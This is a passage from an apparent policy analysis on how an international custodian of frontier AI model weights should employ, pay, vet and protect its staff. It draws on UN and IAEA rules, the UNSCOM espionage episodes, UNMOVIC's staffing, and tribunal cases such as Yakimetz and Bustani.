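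The other difference is that the IAEA Statute imposes a duty of secrecy and Article 100 does not. IAEA staff must not disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties, subject to their responsibilities to the IAEA. The exception lets an inspector report to headquarters information that an operator wants kept secret. The UN puts its duty of secrecy in its staff regulations, which, as Tavadian explains, bar staff from passing unpublished information to outsiders. At the IAEA, the Board of Governors makes the staff regulations, while amending the Statute takes a two-thirds vote in a conference of all the members. A depositor would have good reason to want the duty of secrecy in the treaty, where a few governments on a board could not quietly weaken it.

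The clause suits a custodian even better than it suits the IAEA. An inspector may learn some industrial secrets while visiting a nuclear fuel plant, but holding such secrets would be a custodian's main job. They would include the weights, as well as the test results and technical details that depositors would have to supply with them.

Article VII.G of the IAEA Statute is a single sentence: "In this article the term 'staff' includes guards." Without it, a government might have argued that the guards it supplied were not international officials, since guards need no scientific training. Guards are included because Article IX.H makes the IAEA responsible for protecting the material in its possession against unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure. A guard who takes orders from the host country's interior ministry would offer little protection against seizure by that country. At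 an AI weight custodian, guards would also search people for disks.

Another part of Article IX.H is a poor model for weights. It requires the IAEA to spread its stored nuclear material geographically, so that no one country or region holds a large share. Spreading uranium limits how much any one seizure can take, but a second site for weights would hold a second complete copy unless the custodian split the files or their keys. The second site would also need its own loyal guards.

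### The oath and the Standards of Conduct

The Charter and the Statute are treaties between states, which officials do not sign, so the oath turns their rules into a personal promise. In the version that UN Today prints, new UN staff promise to exercise their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", to act with only the UN's interests in view, and not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside source. The oath's "accept" is more workable than the Charter's "receive", because staff cannot stop a government from sending them instructions.

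The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) contain almost the same oath. The director general swears it aloud before the General Conference, and everyone else swears it before the director general or in writing. The regulations do not expect staff to give up their "national sentiments", but they forbid staff to communicate unpublished information to "any person or government" without authority, even after they leave.

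The International Civil Service Commission's *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* gives more detailed guidance. The Commission regulates pay and conditions across the UN system, including the IAEA. The Standards date from 1954, and the previous revision was in 2012. The Commission decided on a new revision in 2022, took up the final draft in March 2025 and adopted it (International Civil Service Commission, 2025). The UN General Assembly approved the revision on 30 December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System* by the staff representative Garwe (2026).

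The changes to the Standards listed in *Human Resources questions* (2025), from the International Training Centre of the ILO, concern racism, sexual harassment and exploitation, new technologies, social media and data privacy. Spying does not seem to have prompted the revision. In the same document, the Centre asked its board to approve the Standards, because each organisation has to put them into effect itself. A custodian outside the UN system would have to choose between adopting them and writing its own.

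Under paragraph 8 of the Standards, international civil servants are "not, in any sense, representatives of Governments". This applies equally to officials on secondment and to people "whose services have been made available from elsewhere", which seems to describe gratis personnel. Under paragraph 34, people who have left the service "should not" take improper advantage of their former position, including by using or distributing confidential information without authority. Governments are to refrain from unduly influencing officials who are looking for a government job. "Should not" is weaker than the wording of the IAEA's regulations, and paragraph 34 does not stop a government from asking a former official what the work was like.

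### People the rules miss

Article 100 applies to "the Secretary-General and the staff", but much of UNSCOM's work was done by people who may not have been staff. The UN uses the term "expert on mission" for someone who carries out a task for it without joining its staff, as a visiting weapons specialist might. Such a person's duty of independence has to come from a contract or a separate set of rules. The UN issued conduct rules for experts on mission in 2002, after UNSCOM had closed. While UNSCOM operated, that duty depended heavily on the contracts, which Ekéus and Butler later described very differently.

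Lent technicians are in a weaker position than seconded officials. The IAEA regulations let the director general appoint staff on secondment, so seconded officials are staff and take the oath. A technician who arrives with a government's equipment and stays on that government's payroll may never take the oath. Paragraph 8 of the Standards covers people lent from elsewhere, but only if the organisation treats them as international civil servants.

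Contractors are even further from being staff. The employee who replaces a custodian's failed disks might work for the manufacturer. A promise of secrecy in the manufacturer's contract gives the custodian a claim against the company, but it doesn't make the employee answer to the custodian alone. Even individual consultants may not be staff. The IAEA's 1975 regulations on dismissal mention them alongside staff members, which suggests that they are a separate category.

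Article 100's ban on instructions does not cover former staff, because they no longer have official duties. Only a duty of secrecy can still apply to them.

### Four UNSCOM workers under the rules

If everyone at UNSCOM had been an international civil servant bound by today's Standards, some but not all of them would have broken the rules.

A weapons expert who did the job properly and then told officials at home about it would not have broken Article 100(1), which bans seeking or receiving instructions from governments. Passing on unpublished findings, however, would have breached a secrecy clause like the IAEA's, and the IAEA's staff regulations continue that duty after the contract ends. The government that arranged the debriefing probably broke no promise, because it was not trying to influence work that was already over. This may be why American officials acknowledged the debriefings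 so readily.

The designer of the camera relays is a much clearer case. If Gellman's account is right, the designer chose the sites of some stations to suit US intelligence. Choosing sites was part of his official work, so he took outside instructions in the performance of his duties, even on Tavadian's narrow reading. He also used UNSCOM's property for an unauthorised purpose, which paragraph 32 of the Standards forbids. The secrecy clause would have added little, because he collected the Iraqi army's information, not UNSCOM's. The United States broke Article 100(2) by sending him, and would have done so even if he had not counted as staff, provided that the people he misled were staff.

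If Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, used his authority over colleagues to protect the relays for the CIA, as Gellman's sources implied, he would have breached Article 100(1). Paragraph 21 of the International Civil Service Commission's Standards also requires officials to give their supervisors all pertinent facts, which surely include a hidden listening operation.

Ritter is the hardest to judge. When he suspected unauthorised American collection, he took no instructions and leaked nothing. Paragraph 23 of the Standards obliges staff to report breaches to the official responsible for acting on them. Ritter could argue that he complied by giving a memorandum to the deputy chairman, a fellow American, but he failed the organisation by going no further. A reporting duty does not protect a custodian very well if a worried employee can meet it by telling one compatriot.

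### Whether an official can be neutral

All these rules assume that officials can put an organisation ahead of their country. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, apparently thought they could not. He told the American journalist Walter Lippmann in an interview that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Lippmann concluded that the Soviet government no longer believed that an international civil servant could be impartial. At the time, the Soviet government was accusing Hammarskjöld of bias in running the UN military operation in the Congo.

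Hammarskjöld replied at Oxford on 30 May 1961. He accepted that officials have sympathies and ideals, but said they had a duty to be aware of them and keep them from influencing their actions. He pointed out that judges have the same duty. At a press conference two weeks later, he conceded that there is "no neutral man" but maintained that a person of integrity can take neutral action.

He also distinguished staying free of national influence, which he regarded as possible and essential, from staying out of controversy, which was impossible. His critics called both neutrality. He could not avoid controversy because the Security Council gave him vague mandates and then could not agree on what they meant. For example, it authorised military help for the Congo's government, but that mandate offered little guidance once the government had split into rival centres, each with foreign backers. An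 official could rely less on personal judgement by following the decisions of the governing bodies, the Charter and established law, and by consulting the member states.

The Soviet Union did much to make Khrushchev's view true of Soviet nationals. Tavadian recounts the claim of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet under-secretary-general who defected in 1978, that half of the Soviet nationals working for the UN in New York and Geneva were intelligence officers or had intelligence assignments. But this is evidence about a state that used the UN as cover, not about whether officials can act independently when their government leaves them alone. Hammarskjöld thought that officials whose future careers depended on their home governments were in a different position from permanent staff.

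Hammarskjöld's answer works much better for a custodian's release decisions than for staff access to weights. The assessors could give written reasons, as judges do, which others could check against the agreed conditions. Nobody can review a secret copy in the same way, and one person who falls short of the ideal once could make one. That person need not be motivated by patriotism. Tavadian describes a German computer specialist on NATO's staff who was sentenced to seven years in prison in 2013 for selling secrets to Russia. He had been trying to sell passwords to top-secret military programs, and Russian intelligence had already paid him five million dollars.

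Tavadian argues that, whatever their personal feelings, officials owe their independence to the organisation, and that states owe their restraint to the organisation and to other states. The organisation thus stands between its staff and its member states. International law does not normally create direct duties between a state and an individual official. If officials owed their independence directly to governments under national law, governments could enforce that duty in their own courts and use the threat of a lawsuit as pressure.

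He cites a 1955 judgment of the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal in the case of an official called Leff. The tribunal warned that if an organisation helped one government investigate an official for disloyalty, it would have to do the same for all seventy-two of its members, and no official could then work securely.

Tavadian's line protects staff but leaves them dependent on their employer. An engineer whose home state applied pressure could not enforce Article 100(2) and would need the custodian or another member state to object. A company that had deposited weights would be in a weaker position than a government because it would not be a party to the treaty, so its protection would have to come from its deposit agreement with the custodian.

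Tavadian also checked the rules of 35 randomly selected international organisations. All 35 expressly make independence a duty of staff, and 33 recognise loyalty. Founding states would therefore probably accept such clauses without much argument, partly because the clauses put little burden on them. The Soviet Union was itself one of the four powers that proposed Article 100.

### What a custodian's statute should contain

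A custodian could copy both paragraphs of Article 100 almost word for word, but use the IAEA's broader phrase "any source external" and replace "receive" with "accept", as in the oath. It could also adopt Article 101's ranking of competence and integrity above geographical spread, and the secrecy clause of Article VII.F. These provisions belong in the treaty, not only in the staff regulations.

The definition of staff needs to be much wider than in either text. Article VII.G extends the term in one sentence, and a custodian's version could read: "Staff includes any person, whoever employs or pays them, with access to the custodian's premises, machines, keys or confidential information." This would cover visiting experts, lent technicians and contractors. Applying it to people such as plumbers would be inconvenient, so the custodian might exempt anyone it escorts at all times. Each person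 covered should take the oath before getting access.

The custodian's ban on taking outside instructions should omit the words "in the performance of their duties", or at least add a second sentence forbidding staff to use their position or access on behalf of any outsider. Otherwise the ban may not cover a spy whose job is unrelated to the spying. The secrecy rule should state expressly that the duty continues after staff leave, as the IAEA's regulations do.

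The promise by states needs the most new wording. Members should promise not to place anyone with the custodian under a false description, and not to request or accept confidential information from current or former staff except through a channel the custodian has approved. A government could still debrief a returning engineer in private, and the custodian might never find out. But the government could no longer call this normal practice, and if the debriefing became known, other members could object to a definite breach.

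Two further duties have no good equivalent in the Charter or the Statute. Staff should have to report any suspected breach, and any approach from a government, including their own, to at least two officials of different nationalities. The custodian should have to protest when an employee's home state puts pressure on them, and to investigate when a depositor complains. Its power to act against an official who breaks the rules depends on disciplinary procedures and on immunity from national courts, which the treaty would have to settle separately.

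## Who should employ and pay the staff

If an engineer's home state controls their salary or their next job, it can influence them without giving any instruction that the custodian could prove, even if they have sworn an oath to the custodian. The custodian has four main ways to employ people, which differ mostly in how much of this control the home state keeps.

### Four forms of employment

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

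| Form | Who controls pay | Who controls promotion | Likely next employer | Time to find an expert | Cost to the custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratis personnel | Home government | Home government | Home government | Weeks to months | Overheads only |
| Secondment, paid by the custodian | Custodian | Mostly home government | Home government | Months | Full salary, near government rates |
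| Fixed-term direct employment | Custodian | Custodian | A company, a government or the custodian again | Months to a year | Full salary, at market rates for scarce skills |
| Permanent career service | Custodian | Custodian | None before retirement | A year or more | Full salary, pension and retraining |

Gratis personnel arrive quickly because a government has already found and trained them. The UN's war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda borrowed investigators and lawyers while they struggled to fill their own posts. According to the UN's *Summary record of the 50th meeting* (1997), the secretary-general had reported that the prosecutor could not have achieved the same results without them. Lent staff still incur some overhead costs. The UN had a standard overhead charge of 13 per cent, which it applied inconsistently, and UNSCOM covered the overheads of its lent experts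 from its own budget.

Even if the custodian paid its seconded officials, their governments would still decide what jobs they got next. The Soviet Union let its nationals serve at the UN only on secondment because it wanted to keep control over them.

A fixed-term employee does not depend on a government for their current job or their next one, but has to look for work as the contract runs out. For an AI security engineer, the most likely next employer is an AI company, which may be a depositor or a depositor's rival. A permanent career removes that worry. In technical posts, however, AI skills go out of date within a few years, and the custodian might be left with an engineer who can no longer do the work and is hard to replace.

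### How the UN cut back on lent staff

In October 1996 the UN Secretariat had 442 "type II" gratis personnel, people lent to it outside its established schemes for interns, young associate experts and technical advisers. UNSCOM had 112 of them, from 16 states. Another 141, mostly military officers, worked in the peacekeeping department.

Governments argued about lent staff in the General Assembly's budget committee in March 1997. The Dutch delegate, speaking for the European Union, said that bodies such as UNSCOM depended on outside money for their staff and should be able to go on doing so. The Tanzanian delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of 132 developing countries, said he did not doubt the integrity of the people concerned but objected that only governments able to pay to keep an expert in New York could lend one. Of 63 lent posts at the two tribunals, the bloc's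 members had filled one. He added that some of the countries pressing hardest for cuts to the UN's budget saw little wrong with lending it staff. A custodian's founders could unintentionally make it depend on lent staff too, by giving it a demanding job and a small budget.

The General Assembly restricted the use of type II personnel on 15 September 1997. Its resolution, summarised in the UN's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), let the secretary-general accept them only for very specialised work that nobody at the UN could do, or as urgent, temporary help with a new mandate. Saving money was no longer an acceptable reason. Those who remained would have the same duties as staff, including independence under Article 100, and the UN would have to tell all member states when it needed somebody.

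The UN's *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) put the number of these government-paid staff at 204 on 1 November, 130 of them in peacekeeping. The secretary-general warned that sending them all home at once would seriously damage the peacekeeping department, and set a deadline of 31 December 1999 for phasing them out. The plan's list of departments omits UNSCOM, which had used a quarter of the 442 gratis personnel counted a year earlier and still relied mainly on staff paid by governments. This omission accounts for nearly half of the apparent fall from 442 to 204. The reform seems to have missed UNSCOM, where American technicians were running the camera relays.

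The UN never stopped using Type II personnel. According to its *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), their number almost tripled between the 2020–2021 and 2022–2023 budget periods, mainly because the UN needed expertise it lacked, such as in dealing with improvised bombs. Some of the rise may be a recovery from the pandemic. More governments and other bodies were also lending people, so the UN probably depended less on any one of them. Still, the exception for rare expertise has proved broad, and a custodian that copied it could justify borrowing almost any AI security engineer.

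### How UNMOVIC employed its inspectors

Resolution 1284 set a stricter rule for UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, whose staff were to count as international civil servants under Article 100 and come from the broadest possible geographical base. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, a Swede who had previously run the IAEA, had 45 days to submit an organisational plan, which the UN (2000) circulated on 6 April 2000.

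Under Blix's plan, the UN would pay UNMOVIC's staff, and UNMOVIC could take on cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. It would train outside specialists in advance, put them on a roster, and give them UN contracts when it called them up. It would also have its own technical division to install and maintain its equipment, a job that technicians on loan had done for the camera relays.

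UNMOVIC began with much less experience than UNSCOM had built up. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and those still on government contracts had to compete for the new posts. The new rules were partly responsible, but inspectors had also been out of Iraq for sixteen months and had little reason to wait. According to Global Policy Forum's *UN Gets a New Proposal*, many arms control experts had expected a substantially weaker body, and Blix's plan appeared to ease some of their concerns. In early 2003, some American analysts still warned that the recruitment rules might hinder inspections.

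UNMOVIC tried to make up for the lost experience with training. Its courses covered weapons technology, civilian industry, monitoring methods, safety, and how to handle confrontations and respect national sensitivities. Blix gave his lecture *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* at the second course, in Paris in November 2000. The roster of trained people had grown to 178 when UN News published *UN weapons inspections teams ready to work in Iraq if Baghdad cooperates*, and to about 300 by November 2002, according to the IAEA. That was at least three times the 80 to 100 inspectors UNMOVIC expected to have in Iraq by the end of that year.

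The UN's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. By late February, during a changeover of inspectors, UNMOVIC had 202 people in Iraq, according to the Acronym Institute. This shows that an inspectorate that paid its own staff could field a large team. But UNMOVIC had far longer to prepare than UNSCOM had in 1991, because Iraq kept it out for more than two and a half years after Blix's plan. Its inspectors then worked for less than four months before the American-led invasion, too short a time to show whether UN salaries prevent spying.

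UNMOVIC also drew its budget from a small share of Iraq's oil exports, according to its *Basic facts*, so it could afford to hire staff rather than ask governments for them. A custodian could get a similar income by charging depositors and member states a fixed fee.

UNMOVIC had more trouble keeping experts than training them. UN News' *UN panel ready to inspect for prohibited arms at Security Council’s request* describes a period when UNMOVIC had 51 professionals from 24 countries at its headquarters and was waiting for the Council to decide on its role. UNMOVIC's advisory board worried about further resignations and noted that trained experts were hard to reassemble once they had dispersed. A custodian might also go years without a release, which its best engineers would probably find boring.

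### Which states get the posts

Governments want their nationals in senior international jobs. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) reports that the five permanent members of the Security Council, which make up under 3 per cent of the UN's membership, received more than 20 per cent of senior nominations between 1995 and 2022. France has long held the top post in peacekeeping, the United States in political affairs, and Russia in counter-terrorism. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring member state dominance over UN senior appointments* identifies 23 such posts in the Secretariat, about 15 per cent of the posts at the two grades below secretary-general.

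Small countries also do well, with Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland holding the highest number of senior UN posts per capita between 1947 and 2007. Hard lobbying may explain this, but a reputation for fairness may explain it equally well.

The lobbying is well documented. UN officials interviewed for *Behind closed doors* (2024) described three informal methods that governments use: exploiting their financial contributions, cultivating social networks, and grooming candidates through education and other institutions. The study also links these methods to access to sensitive information, which a custodian would have most reason to fear. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026), in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, argue that populist leaders prefer political appointees to experts, partly because they want more control over the organisation.

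The trend across whole secretariats is more encouraging. Parizek found in *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* that staff in the UN system became more representative of the world's population between 1997 and 2015, mainly at the expense of powerful states. So a custodian could realistically resist pressure over its ordinary posts, though senior posts would be harder to defend.

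All of this is evidence about what governments want. A government may lobby for a post for prestige, or because it wrongly expects its national to help it, so the studies of how staff behave are a better guide to the danger.

### Whether staff favour their home states

The most relevant study concerns national officials on loan to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *National officials working for the commission display a surprising amount of independence*, surveyed all 1,098 of them in early 2011 and received about 400 replies. The Commission calls these officials seconded, but their home employers still pay their salaries, so by the definitions used here they are gratis personnel. They may stay for up to six years and usually go home afterwards. One would therefore expect them to be the international officials most likely to serve their governments.

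The survey asked the officials how far they felt they represented the Commission and how far their own government, and whose interests they stressed when making a proposal. On both measures they leaned towards the Commission. Those who expected to return home were only slightly less independent, if at all. Equal treatment mattered more, and officials who felt they were treated like permanent staff identified more closely with the Commission.

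The survey supports secondment, but less strongly than it appears to. Nearly two thirds of the officials did not reply, and an official who was secretly working for a ministry would be unlikely to admit it. The finding on equal treatment could also have cause and effect reversed, if people who already feel loyal are quicker to feel that they belong.

Two related studies are less reassuring. Murdoch, Trondal and Geys found in *Representative bureaucracy* that experts from countries that wanted stronger national powers were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their government. *Tensions of governance in the European Commission*, which also covers people who had already gone home, concludes that secondment creates little lasting loyalty to the EU. An engineer could therefore serve a custodian faithfully for four years, then go home and feel free to talk about confidential work.

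Records of actual decisions are better evidence than surveys. In *Divided loyalties?*, Heinzel (2021) examined more than 50,000 contracts in 1,729 World Bank projects between 2000 and 2017, comparing those overseen by the same project supervisors in their home countries and abroad. Local companies were about 19 to 21 percentage points more likely to win a contract when the supervisor was at home. The gap shrank to 6 points once he allowed for each country's circumstances in each year.

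Heinzel then checked whether the supervisors were bending the rules. If they were, they should have used restricted bidding, which shuts out competitors, more often. Restricted bidding was 7 to 8 points less common when supervisors were in their home countries, or no different in his strictest comparison. He concluded that they were using local knowledge to find good suppliers, which the World Bank wants. His conclusion is reasonable, but restricted bidding is only one sign of favouritism. A supervisor can also favour a compatriot in an open competition by judging their bid generously, and the contract data would not show it. A custodian's assessors would have the same kind of discretion over a release.

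Staff can be biased for reasons other than nationality. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, followed 835 officials of the International Monetary Fund who led its dealings with individual countries between 1980 and 2016. They used each official's strictness in other countries to predict the terms of the loan the official was handling. An official one standard deviation stricter than average attached about two extra conditions to a loan, an increase of 6 per cent. The officials' university training helped to explain their leanings, but working at the Fund did not seem to change them. This is some evidence against the hope that a long career in an organisation will change a person's outlook.

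The effect of personal ideology was no longer statistically significant when the borrower was a close ally of the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder. Lang and colleagues expect officials' own views to matter most when powerful states have little at stake. Powerful states would have a lot at stake in almost any release of a frontier model, so a custodian should worry more about pressure from governments than about its assessors' personal views.

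A mixed staff also has practical value. Roberts (2025), in *Geographic Representation and Information Capacity in International Organizations*, found that the European Commission forecast a country's economy more accurately when it employed more people from that country. A custodian deciding whether the US government had good cause to cut off access to a model would want somebody who understood American export law. However, Heinzel cites survey evidence that UN workers regard colleagues posted abroad as more impartial than those working in their own countries. This evidence may come from Eckhard and Parízek's (2020) *Global Survey on Staff Diversity in International Public Administration*, which covered 306 staff of UN bodies. It concerns the staff's reputation for impartiality rather than their conduct, but a custodian would need both.

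These studies offer little evidence that most international officials work for their home states. But they measure averages, and a custodian has to plan for the worst employee it is likely to hire. The case against letting governments pay the staff rests mainly on UNSCOM, where a few technicians lent by governments did most of the damage.

### Arrangements for each type of post

The best AI security engineers come from only a few countries, so the custodian should identify the jobs that need them, such as testing a newly deposited model and designing the defences. Competent systems engineers, who can be found in many countries, can replace disks, install updates and check logs. Looking after a key share, one of several pieces of a secret key, takes reliability and some training.

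An engineer with scarce skills might cost $800,000 a year at company rates, an ordinary professional $250,000 and a guard $120,000, all including overheads. These are round guesses that a real custodian would have to test against the market.

The custodian should hire scarce engineers directly for about five years, at the rates companies pay. Twenty of them would cost $16 million a year, $11 million more than at the ordinary professional rate. The whole sum is small compared with the cost of training one frontier model, though member states may dislike paying an engineer more than a minister. The custodian should hold back perhaps a quarter of each engineer's pay until three years after they leave, and cancel it if they break the duty of secrecy. After three years, most of what they knew would be out of date. Recruits would want higher pay in return for the wait, so the cost would be somewhat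 above $16 million a year.

Systems engineers should also be direct employees on fixed terms. The custodian should recruit them from countries without a leading AI company, and can train them itself, as UNMOVIC did. Twenty engineers would cost $5 million a year, and if each needed a year of training before working on a live machine, the custodian would pay another $5 million before it opened. Their contracts should give them the same status as permanent staff, since this costs very little and the Commission survey suggests it may help.

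Permanent careers suit key holders, lawyers and release assessors best, because their work depends on judgement and discretion, and they should not be wondering which government might employ them next. Thirty people would cost $7.5 million a year. Bad hires would stay longer, and assessors who never left would need regular retraining to understand new models. The custodian could pay for seconded officials to explain their countries' laws, but these officials should have no vote on a release and no access to any key.

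The custodian should employ its own guards, even though a host government would offer them for free. Covering one position day and night takes about five people, so four positions at one site would take twenty guards and cost $2.4 million a year.

A custodian will sometimes need a specialist it could not keep busy all year, such as an expert in a particular chip. It should keep a roster and pay each specialist under a short contract, as UNMOVIC did. At UNMOVIC's ratio, it would have to train about thirty specialists to have ten available. Specialists who have never handled the custodian's machines will be slower than permanent staff, and an employee would have to accompany them.

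Candidates for senior management should apply in their own names, without a government's nomination, and nobody should succeed a compatriot as head, deputy head or chief of security. If Duelfer did know about the camera relays, his case shows how much a well-placed deputy can do for a home state. The succession rule could reduce the custodian's funding, because a large contributor that expected to keep a senior post may give less once it can't.

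The permanent and fixed-term posts cost about $31 million a year, excluding management, the roster, buildings and computers. Engineers with scarce skills account for just over half of that.

A custodian should refuse gratis personnel for any work on its machines, keys, files or buildings, even before the first weights arrive. A lent technician who wires an empty server room can leave something hidden in it, much as the camera-relay technicians did. Governments could still lend instructors to teach on a mock-up that differs from the real site. Without borrowed engineers, the custodian might open a year later. A government that wants to speed this up could give the custodian the money for a salary and let it choose whom to hire.

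## Vetting staff and protecting them from their own governments

A custodian that employs its own engineers has to vet them, and their home states usually hold the best records. A government knows whether one of its nationals has a conviction, unpaid taxes or a past in its intelligence service. An international body has no police force and can look up very little of this itself. NATO therefore has each member state clear its own nationals.

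A state that clears its nationals for work at the custodian can influence which of them are hired. It can block a candidate it dislikes by reporting doubts that it need not explain, and vouch for one who has agreed to work for it. A clean file is therefore least useful for detecting agents planted by the state, since its intelligence service would make sure their files were clean. If clearances need renewing, the state can also threaten to end the career of anyone who displeases it. But a custodian that ignored national files altogether would sometimes hire people whom a simple check with their home state would have ruled out.

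### American loyalty checks at the UN

In the early 1950s American politicians alleged that communists had infiltrated the UN's staff. According to the National Archives' *Classification 138*, Trygve Lie, the UN's first secretary-general, had asked for checks on American employees as early as 1949, over the objections of Russia, Canada and the UN's own employee groups. President Truman set up a formal system of checks on 9 January 1953. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422* opens by citing a Commission of Jurists that had advised the secretary-general on which Americans he should not employ.

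*David Ozonoff, Plaintiff, Appellee, v. William P. Berzak, et al* (Breyer, 1984), a US appeals court judgment, reprints the order as later presidents amended it. Under the order, the UN sent the State Department the name of every American it employed or was considering. Officials searched the files of the FBI and other agencies, and any derogatory information led to a full FBI investigation. A Loyalty Board then offered the person a hearing and wrote an advisory opinion, which the secretary of state passed to the secretary-general.

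The Board had to decide whether there was reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the US government. That is the wrong test for an international employer, because an American who briefed Washington every week would have passed easily, while one who refused on principle might have raised doubts.

Peter Duberg and David Leff worked for Unesco, the UN's educational and scientific organisation in Paris, and refused to take part. The International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (1956) sets out the facts of Duberg's case, because those of Leff's case and two others were essentially the same. Duberg ignored a questionnaire in February 1953 and another a year later. In June 1954 the Board invited him to appear before it at the US embassy in Paris, and in July he told Unesco's director-general that his conscience did not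 allow him to go.

The director-general had just promised a one-year extension to all professional staff whose contracts were about to end, provided that Unesco needed them and they met its standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. He refused to extend Duberg's contract. Nobody had questioned Duberg's competence or efficiency, but the director-general wrote that refusing to appear before the Board was inconsistent with the integrity Unesco required.

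Unesco's appeals board sided with Duberg, but the director-general overruled it. The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which also hears Unesco's staff disputes, then found for Duberg, Leff and a third colleague in April 1955 and for a fourth in October. Leff had at least one earlier case before the tribunal, *Leff v. United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1954), which concerned his refusal to appear before a national judicial authority. Tavadian cites the 1955 judgment in Leff's favour for the principle that an organisation which helps one government investigate its nationals must help all governments do so.

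Unesco's executive board challenged the tribunal's authority to hear the cases. In 1956 the International Court of Justice upheld that authority by ten votes to three, so the judgments stood. The court declined to say whether the tribunal could rule on how a director-general should deal with a member state. The principle in Leff's case therefore rests only on the tribunal's authority.

The director-general let staff contracts expire instead of dismissing anyone, and he interpreted "integrity" in a way that suited the home state. A custodian that hired engineers on five-year contracts could do the same. Its statute should say that refusing to answer a home state's loyalty inquiry is not evidence of a lack of integrity, and should let a tribunal review non-renewals as well as dismissals.

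The screening found very few people with communist affiliations, according to the National Archives. By 1975 the FBI thought the main subversive problem at the UN was Russian nationals, whom the American checks did not cover. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a screening agreement with the United States and apparently with no other country. The checks may have deterred some American spies from applying, but they could do nothing about spies from other countries.

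The American courts eventually objected too. David Ozonoff, a doctor, went through a check lasting several months in 1970 and passed, which allowed him to write a monograph for the WHO. When he applied again, the WHO would not proceed until he went through another check. In 1984 Breyer and two colleagues held that the order violated his freedom of speech, because it let the Board count "advocacy of revolution" and advocacy of sedition against an applicant. They gave some weight to the WHO's role in fighting disease. A custodian of frontier models would do much more sensitive work, and American courts might well accept a check on its staff that was limited to spying, sabotage and leaks.

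### Soviet secondments and the Yakimetz case

The Soviet Union let its nationals serve at the UN only on secondment, so Moscow could bring any of them home by declining to extend the secondment. McDiarmid (1958), in *Position of U.S.S.R. Nationals in the Secretariat*, counted 34 Soviet nationals in internationally recruited posts, while the UN's formula for geographical balance gave a desirable range of 136 to 181. Moscow's reluctance to let people leave permanently may explain part of the gap. The Heritage Foundation's *By Breaking the Rules, Moscow Keeps a Tight Grip on the U.K*, a polemic from a conservative American think tank, argued that the Soviet bloc used secondment to keep control of key posts. The motive is plausible, since a government can easily refill a post that one of its officials vacates every few years.

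The case of Vladimir Yakimetz shows what happened when one seconded UN official broke with his government. He rejoined the UN in 1977 on a five-year secondment and worked as a reviser of Russian translations, then as a programme officer, according to a United Nations summary of the case. The International Court of Justice's *Reading of the Advisory Opinion* (1987) describes what followed. The UN extended his contract to December 1983, and early that year it asked whether he could accept a further extension. On 9 February he applied for asylum in the United States, and the next day he told the Soviet authorities that he was resigning from all his government posts. In November the UN told him that it did not intend to extend his contract. Remarks by UN officials, quoted in the press, suggested that Soviet opposition was the reason.

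Yakimetz relied on a General Assembly resolution that promised "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent post to staff who had served well for five years. The UN's administrative tribunal ruled against him. It held that the secretary-general could decide what reasonable consideration meant, and that there was no evidence the secretary-general had sought instructions or let a government's wishes prevail. The International Court of Justice found, by eleven votes to three, that the tribunal had made no error in its reading of the Charter. The Court added that the tribunal had no power to rule on whether the Soviet Union had applied improper pressure.

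*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* called the tribunal's judgment "spangled with error". Schwebel and two other judges thought the secretary-general had never given Yakimetz reasonable consideration, and they saw the outcome as a direct challenge to the staff's independence. Their account of what happened in 1983 seems more convincing, though the majority had a narrower task and could not retry the facts.

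The case did settle one point in officials' favour. The secretary-general had argued that seconded and other fixed-term staff have no contractual duty to stay on good terms with a government, and that breaking with one is no ground for ending a contract. The tribunal had cast doubt on this by citing a "widely held belief" that people who cut ties with their country no longer qualified for UN employment. According to the United Nations survey of practice in those years, the Court traced the belief to a few delegates' speeches in 1953 and corrected the tribunal.

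So Yakimetz lost his job even though the principle supported him. The secretary-general had wide discretion, and an official can rarely prove what an ambassador said in private. Whenever a custodian decides not to renew an employee's contract, it should have to give the employee written reasons and disclose any contact with the home state about the decision. If the employee disputes the reasons, the custodian should have to show that the home state's wishes played no part.

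### The removal of José Bustani

A government can also try to force out an official of another nationality, including the head of the organisation. José Bustani, a Brazilian, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. The member states renewed his term in May 2000, a year early and by acclamation. In March 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked the executive council to call on him to resign. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against and eighteen abstained, so it fell well short of the two thirds of all members it needed.

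The United States then called a special session of all the member states. On 22 April they voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to end his appointment at once. The only stated reason was a "lack of confidence" in him. American officials had accused him of managing money poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. He said the real motive was political, and that Washington had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

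The OPCW argued that the director-general was not a member of staff and that his removal was a political decision, which no tribunal could review. The ILO's Administrative Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that member states could not have "unfettered discretion" to remove the head of an organisation, because all its officials would then be exposed to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify an early removal, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not had. The tribunal awarded him his salary up to May 2005, when his term would have ended, and 50,000 euros for the injury to him personally.

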